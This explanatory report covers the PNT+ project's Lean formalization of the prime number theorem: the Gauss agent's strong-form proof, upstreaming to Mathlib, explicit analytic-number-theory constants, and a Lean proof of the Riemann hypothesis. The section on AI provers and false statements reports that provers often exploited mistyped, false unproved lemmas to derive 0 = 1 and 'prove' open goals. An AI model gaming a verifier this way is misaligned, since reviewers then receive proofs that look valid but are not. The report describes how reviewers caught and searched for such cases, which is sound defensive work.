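If β were too close to 1, the left side would exceed the right when σ − 1 is a small multiple of 1/log γ. So 1 − β is at least some positive constant divided by log γ.

In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. released a Lean proof of the strong form, produced largely by its AI agent Gauss. The proof has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. In the abstract of their talk *Gauss*, Lichtman and Han (2025) presented it as completing the challenge that Kontorovich and Tao had set in January 2024.

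People still did part of the work. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. explained who did what in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025). Gauss wrote the files on complex analysis, ζ′/ζ and the zero-free region. The company adapted the last stage from PNT+, which it could do because the contour argument is the same for both forms. It changed a few statements to fit the new exponent and used Gauss to repair the proofs. People wrote the blueprint, though AI produced some of its informal proofs. People also checked the critical Lean statements and, when Gauss could not complete a step, broke it into smaller ones. Hales calls the result a "quasi-autoformalization" because of this human involvement. Adam Topaz, a mathematician who contributes to Mathlib, thought that most of the blueprint's lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof, but still found the result really impressive.

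Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, noted that Math, Inc. had contrasted its three weeks with the original project's 18 months. The two periods cover different work, so the implied speed-up of about 26 times is not a like-for-like comparison. The 18 months include the weak form, a summer with hardly any public activity, and the time newcomers spent learning Lean. In that time the original project also produced the medium proof, part of which Gauss's team reused.

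Song and Yao are a better comparison. By Kontorovich's account, they took one month without such an agent, working with Isabelle's much bigger library of complex analysis. Gauss took three weeks, which is not much less, but it had to supply complex analysis that Mathlib lacked. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent could make up for gaps in a library, but weak evidence for any particular speed-up. A fair estimate of the speed-up would also have to count the hours people spent on the blueprint.

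Rute counted only about 30 definitions in the code, all basic, and doubted that the method could scale to Fermat's Last Theorem yet. The Anthropic proof of that theorem came a year later.

### What PNT+ did with the Gauss proof

Math, Inc. had told both organisers about the result some weeks before. Kontorovich called it a great achievement with "many caveats", and on 12 September he asked for a volunteer to merge it (Kontorovich 2025, *Merging with Morph*; Morph was the company's earlier name). He guessed that PNT+ needed about 1,000 lines, mainly for Borel–Carathéodory. Song, who wrote the Isabelle proof, had claimed that theorem for PNT+, but Math, Inc. finished first in Lean.

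Irving estimated that PNT+ would need about half of the code, and saw little value in copying it without also tidying it up. The code disabled most linters, programs that flag poor code, and some of its results had unnecessary hypotheses. Tao wanted a new blueprint designed for people. He thought the episode had revealed the organisers' unstated goals for how the proof should be structured and how volunteers should reach it. He was happy to leave routine lemmas to AI, but expected a proof written or reorganised by people to be a better starting point for Chebotarev's theorem.

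PNT+ therefore reused the plan but not the code. Preston Tranbarger offered to import the text of the blueprint, and volunteers began writing the Lean proofs again. Maksym Radziwill proved the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, then a related bound on derivatives that was at least four times better than the one in the blueprint.

The rewrite soon slowed down. In January 2026 Steven Rossi asked whether the project still wanted its own version of the derivative bound, and learned that Radziwill had finished one but never submitted it (Rossi 2026, *Math-Inc Pulls*). Irving then found a gap in the blueprint, where one proof treated the logarithm of a complex function as single-valued instead of constructing it by integrating f′/f. A Lean proof of the strong form has existed since September 2025, but it is in Math, Inc.'s repository, and Reservoir still lists the strong form as an objective of PNT+.

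### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can now do far better than the strong form. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of ζ has real part 1/2. The error term becomes

ψ(x) = x + O(√x (log x)²)

This follows from a contour argument like the one above, except that the line can now be moved almost to real part 1/2, where xˢ has size about √x. At log x = 10¹⁰, the error is about 10^(−2.17 billion) times x, so x and ψ(x) agree in roughly the first half of their digits. No improvement can bring the exponent of x in the error below 1/2, because ζ has zeros with real part 1/2.

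The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a Lean library of 17 million lines. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), Kontorovich had imagined AI producing either a "million-line, dense, incomprehensible proof" of the hypothesis or a beautiful one. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, two tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the underlying logic.

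The library depends directly only on Mathlib, not on PNT+. It uses Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll had formalized. Every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib's ζ has an arbitrary value at its pole, s = 1. This once caused some embarrassment, because the hypothesis as Loeffler first announced it would have been trivially false if that value had been 0. Loeffler and Stoll worked out that ζ(1) in Mathlib is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant.

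The certified theorem is about zeros only. To get the new error term in Lean, somebody also has to formalize the step from the zeros to ψ(x).

### Chebotarev's theorem

PNT+ has not proved Chebotarev's theorem, its stretch goal. In February 2025 Tao sketched a route based on lecture notes by his colleague Romyar Sharifi (Tao 2025, *What route to take to Chebotarev?*). The first stage handles polynomials such as xⁿ − 1, where the theorem amounts to counting primes in progressions. The second handles polynomials whose symmetries commute, and the third handles all polynomials. Only the first stage needs much analysis. The other two are mostly algebraic number theory, which is not Tao's field. In January 2026 he called all three stages "very sketchy" and opened an issue asking an expert to write a proper blueprint for the first.

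Kontorovich doubted that the proof needed so many cases. He thought it should work much like the proof of Dirichlet's theorem, given the tools from the medium form and enough algebraic number theory in Lean. He was not sure whether Lean already had enough.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not show whether Lean now has Chebotarev's theorem in full. The classical argument uses Chebotarev's theorem mainly to find primes with a prescribed behaviour, which requires knowing only that such primes exist, not what proportion of all primes they make up.

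## What has entered Mathlib, and what is the repository used for now?

Mathlib now has Dirichlet's theorem, Chebyshev's bounds and some of the Fourier analysis that PNT+ needed, but apparently still lacks the prime number theorem. People working alongside the project contributed much of this material. The repository, meanwhile, has come to house estimates in which every constant is a specific number.

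### Four levels of quality

In May 2026 Tao (2026), in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, sorted formal proofs into four levels:

| Level | Priority | Tao's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Reuse, generality and a consistent style | Mathlib, Bourbaki |
| Publication | Careful editing, but for a specific application | PNT+, published papers |
| Prototype | Fast writing and fast changes | IEANTN, lecture notes |
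| Bare proof | Only that the theorem is true, or that someone can formalize it | None |

Bourbaki is the pen name of a group of mathematicians who rewrote much of their subject as one systematic treatise. Tao launched the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network (IEANTN) inside the PNT+ repository in 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released six months after Tao's slides, is a good example of a bare proof.

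### Why upstreaming is slow

Upstreaming a result means moving it from a project's own repository, such as PNT+, into Mathlib. On 25 November 2024, the day Dirichlet's theorem entered Mathlib, Stoll suggested the Wiener–Ikehara theorem as the next candidate for upstreaming. Contributors usually send Mathlib a series of pull requests of 100 to 300 lines each, because reviewers can manage that much at a time and their comments on one may change the next. The final series for Dirichlet's theorem had 15 pull requests. In the discussion under Kontorovich's sixth task list, Stoll guessed that Wiener–Ikehara would take 10 to 20, unless other material had to be added first. Beffara replied the next day that some did, mostly on approximating functions by ones that vanish outside a bounded set.

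Kontorovich asked whether volunteers could divide this work as they had divided the proofs. He was doubtful, because every piece would need the right name, place and generality, and a change to one pull request could break all the later ones. Loeffler did not think the job could be done well in parallel either. Mathlib's main copy, unlike PNT+'s, must never contain a sorry, so each pull request has to wait for the ones it depends on. Loeffler suggested that volunteers could at least polish the proofs in parallel before anyone submitted them.

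Kontorovich understood that Mathlib wanted the "final" form of a theorem, but Stoll wanted some version of the prime number theorem in Mathlib soon and was happy for people to rework it once stronger forms existed.

Meanwhile, Mathlib is gaining its own versions of tools in PNT+. In December 2024 Irving noticed that Mathlib now had Abel summation, a discrete form of integration by parts, which PNT+ had already proved. PNT+ also had its own definition of the Mellin transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. Irving thought replacing it with Mathlib's would be easy but tedious.

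Generality can also delay the mathematics. In January 2026 Helfgott needed integration by parts for functions of bounded variation, whose total rise and fall is finite. Gouëzel had just constructed the measure that Mathlib needed for this, but expected the review to take a while because the code was long. Helfgott did not want to wait, so in the thread for Tao's log he proposed a small theory of the older Riemann–Stieltjes integral, which he was drafting with Aristotle. The integral would appear only inside proofs, so the theorem statements would not have to change once Mathlib included the measure.

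### What has gone in

Dirichlet's theorem did not come from PNT+ code. Stoll, Loeffler and Chris Birkbeck had developed the material on L-functions in a separate project, EulerProducts.

PNT+ relied on Mathlib for Fourier analysis. The smoothed sum in the Wiener–Ikehara proof has weights given by a Fourier transform ĝ. Choosing these weights freely requires knowing that every suitable function is the Fourier transform of another. By May 2024, Mathlib contained this result for Schwartz functions, which are smooth and, along with all their derivatives, decay faster than any inverse power of x. In *mathlib bump*, Gouëzel (2024) updated PNT+ to use this result.

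Tao lists Chebyshev's bounds among IEANTN's results and marks them as upstreamed to Mathlib. Mertens' theorems on sums over primes and the first-order Euler–Maclaurin formula are planned to follow.

The prime number theorem is not on that list and is probably still missing from Mathlib. The list covers only IEANTN, so the omission is weak evidence by itself, but Kontorovich also said in his 2025 slides that Mathlib lacked the theorem.

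### Use in other proofs

Others can use a theorem that is not in Mathlib. Liu, who proved Tasks 5 and 6 of the October 2024 list, needed the growth of π(x) to prove that ζ(3) = 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is irrational. The proof is in *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3) in Lean 4* (Liu, Zhang and Zhi, 2025).

They follow a proof by Frits Beukers, which constructs whole numbers aₙ and bₙ such that aₙ + bₙζ(3) is never zero but tends to zero. If ζ(3) were a fraction with denominator q, this quantity would be at least 1/q in size, so it could not tend to zero. To make aₙ and bₙ whole numbers, the proof multiplies a certain integral by dₙ³, where dₙ is the least common multiple of 1, …, n. The integral is at most 2ζ(3)/24ⁿ, so dₙ³ has to grow more slowly than 24ⁿ. By the prime number theorem, dₙ grows roughly like eⁿ, and e³ is about 20.1, so dₙ³ is below 21ⁿ for large n. Chebyshev's constant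 of 1.11 would not be enough, because it allows dₙ³ to grow like 28ⁿ.

Another example is *ErdosUnitDistance*, which lists both PNT+ and Mathlib among its dependencies. It is a Lean version of Alpöge's 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Erdős, which said that for some constant C, at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Readers do not have to audit PNT+ to trust the result, because a companion repository, *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, states the theorem in a short file using only Mathlib, and a separate tool checks that *ErdosUnitDistance* proves that statement.

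### Why explicit constants need so much care

The strong form of the prime number theorem holds for some positive constant c, but the theorem doesn't give its value. This is enough for results about sufficiently large numbers, such as Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Helfgott's 2013 proof covers every odd number above 5. He needed explicit constants to find a point beyond which the argument works, and a computer to check the numbers below it.

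An unspecified constant can absorb a small slip in a proof. With explicit constants, a single arithmetic error can make every later bound untrustworthy, according to IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*. (IPAM is the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics at UCLA, which hosts the network.)

One example is a lemma from January 2026 that, for ε between 0 and 1/89,693², a certain product is at least 1 + 3.37ε − 0.01ε². Three of the factors are 1 + ε/1.000675ᵏ, for k = 2, 4 and 6, and another is 1 + 3ε/8. The coefficient of ε in the product is about 3.367, which is less than 3.37, so the lemma was false. The coefficient would be about 3.375 if 1.000675 were replaced by 1. Aristotle disproved the lemma immediately. Monticone could prove it with 3.36 in place of 3.37, and Tao thought the smaller constant would be enough for the later steps. He remarked that he had simplified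 the expression as a person would, although an AI could have worked with the messy version directly.

IPAM considers such calculations ideal for AI because they are extremely tedious and do not give mathematicians new insights or techniques. Tao adds that the work is unlikely to compete with projects led by people. Math, Inc., the company behind Gauss, sponsors the network, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is still reasonable, since few people would volunteer to recalculate someone else's constants.

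### The "living spreadsheet"

The network has four kinds of estimate, and each kind feeds into the next:

| Kind | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zeta function | The zeros of ζ | Up to height 3 × 10¹², all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2 |
| Primary | ψ(x) and similar sums | A bound on the difference between ψ(x) and x |
| Secondary | π(x), gaps between primes and so on | For x ≥ 89,693, there is a prime between x and x(1 + 1/(log x)³) |
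| Tertiary | Other problems about numbers | Which least common multiples are "highly abundant" |

When someone improves a zero-free region, it may take years to work the new constant through the later papers. Tao wants a "living spreadsheet" that does this in hours or days. Tao (2026), in *Experimental refactoring of LCM.lean*, describes a test in which his student Xinjie He refactored the file about least common multiples into two layers. One layer holds Lean proofs with no specific constants, and the other holds the constants as parameters that must satisfy certain inequalities. AI tools can then look for new values, and Lean can check that the inequalities hold.

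By May 2026, Tao's students were developing tools that could turn a large collection of bounds on ψ(x) into bounds on related functions. A run took several hours of AI computation and was not guaranteed to find the best possible bounds. The tools worked well when the constants changed only a little.

### One bound in numbers

The function θ(x) adds up log p over the primes up to x, without the higher powers that ψ(x) includes. For example, θ(10) = log 210, or about 5.35. In 2022 Andrew Fiori, Habiba Kadiri and Joshua Swidinsky proved that, for all x ≥ 2,

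|θ(x) − x| ≤ 121.0961 · x · (log x/R)^(3/2) · exp(−2√(log x/R))

where R = 5.5666305. The constant R comes from a zero-free region of width 1/(R log t) at height t. A zero at that height contributes at most about

x · exp(−log x/(R log t) − log t)

to the error. This is largest when the two terms in the exponent are equal, at log t = √(log x/R), which gives the exponential factor in the bound.

The formula holds for every x but is useful only when x is enormous. Fiori, Kadiri and Swidinsky therefore also published large tables of simpler bounds. According to one entry, |θ(x) − x| is at most 5.9651 × 10⁻⁷x for all x ≥ e³⁰ (about 10.7 trillion).

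| x | Bound from the formula | Bound from the table entry |
|---|---|---|
| e³⁰ | 14.6x | 0.000000597x |
| e¹⁰⁰ | 1.92x | 0.000000597x |
| e¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00000067x | 0.000000597x |

At x = e³⁰, the table entry puts θ(x) within about 6.4 million of x, while the formula does not rule out θ(x) = 0. The formula gives a better bound than the entry only once x reaches about 440 digits.

### Results up to August 2026

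A number is highly abundant if its divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number. The divisors of 12, for example, add up to 28. Someone asked on the website MathOverflow about Lₙ, the least common multiple of 1, …, n. Lₙ is highly abundant exactly when n is at most 70 or in one of the ranges 81 to 96, 125 to 148, or 169 to 172.

For large n, the proof replaces three primes just below n in Lₙ with a slightly smaller factor built from primes just above √n. The new number is smaller than Lₙ, but its divisors add up to at least as much. Pierre Dusart's estimate, the secondary example in the table of four kinds, guarantees that these primes exist once √n reaches 89,693, when n is about 8 billion. Computation covers the smaller cases. The Lean proof is complete except that it assumes Dusart's estimate. In January Tao thought the project was very far from formalizing the estimate, because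 it relies on a chain of earlier papers.

Erdős problem 392 is to find how few factors are needed to write n! as a product of numbers no larger than n². For instance, 10! = 36 · 40 · 40 · 63, and three factors of at most 100 would be too few. Since log n! is about n log n − n, at least about n/2 − n/(2 log n) factors are always needed. The theorem is that this many factors are enough, up to an error small compared with n/log n.

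Several volunteers and Tao's students had proved most of the steps by late January 2026, and Kontorovich took the last unclaimed task. It grew to about 700 lines because off-by-one indexing errors required changes throughout the proof. He set Claude and GPT against each other, but both got stuck, so he had to work through the proof himself. He described the result for this task as roughly one third human, one third Claude and one third GPT.

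By May the network also included Ramanujan's inequality, π(x)² < (ex/log x) · π(x/e) for large x, and Costa Pereira's inequalities, which bound the difference between ψ and θ. Volunteers had entered many other published results as statements without proofs.

They also found errors in the literature. Most were minor, though a few required help from the original authors and some led to slightly weaker results. Many published tables were wrong in the last digit because people had computed them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. To absorb these errors, the Lean version of each table now multiplies its bounds by a safety margin such as 1.01, which would raise the constant 5.9651 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6.025 × 10⁻⁷. Later tables in the chain get slightly larger margins, such as 1.02, so that a small correction to one table does not break the next.

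In August 2026 the network began moving to its own repository, according to a notice on Reservoir. Volunteers can finish tasks they have already claimed in PNT+, but new contributions go to the new repository. The maintainers plan to trim the old code after the move, leaving PNT+ with its original targets.

### AI provers and false statements

Entering results without proofs is risky because if someone mistypes a published theorem and makes it false, any statement follows from it. Tao reports that AI provers often exploited such mistakes.

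His slides, for example, leave out the factor x in the formula of Fiori, Kadiri and Swidinsky. Without it, the right side tends to 0 as x grows, which is impossible because θ(x) jumps by log p at every prime p. If somebody typed that version into Lean with a sorry in place of the proof, a prover could deduce that 0 = 1 and then "prove" every open lemma in the repository.

Reviewers usually caught these cases at once, because the proofs were suspiciously easy. A few went unnoticed until later, when difficult results also turned out to be mysteriously easy. AI provers also helped find errors. In January, Aristotle disproved a lemma in which someone had left out "1/" in front of a large expression. Tao's group also used such tools to search the whole repository for false statements, with reasonable success, but the searches were far from comprehensive.

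### What the Riemann hypothesis changes

Before November 2026, explicit estimates had to make do with partial knowledge of the zeros. Helfgott and Andrés Chirre, for example, had a bound that depends on the height T up to which people have checked the Riemann hypothesis:

|ψ(x) − x| ≤ πx/(T − π/3 − 1) + C(T)√x

With T = 3 × 10¹², the first term is about 10⁻¹²x, however large x is. Now T can be any height, but C(T) grows with T, so we can't just let T go to infinity. Taking T near √x reduces the first term to about π√x.

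In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then |θ(x) − x| is less than √x(log x)²/(8π) for all x ≥ 599. At e¹⁰⁰⁰ this bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹³x, compared with 6.7 × 10⁻⁷x from the zero-free region. But at e³⁰ it is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵x, which is 18 times worse than the published table entry, so the network still needs computed bounds for moderate x. Explicit zero-free regions and limits on the number of zeros off the critical line, both future goals in Tao's May slides, now serve little purpose for ζ itself.

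The proof could also remove the assumption from the theorem on least common multiples. For x ≥ e³⁰, Schoenfeld's bound implies that θ increases between x and x(1 + 1/(log x)³), so that interval contains a prime. Tables of prime gaps cover smaller x. Somebody would still have to formalize Schoenfeld's argument and the tables. The network could then either load the 17-million-line library or state the hypothesis with a sorry. That sorry would be safer than most because the Lean community has certified a proof of Mathlib's statement.

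Tao has not said publicly how he would use the result in the network. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof was "enormous" and that he expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it. He added that they at least had a human author to help them.
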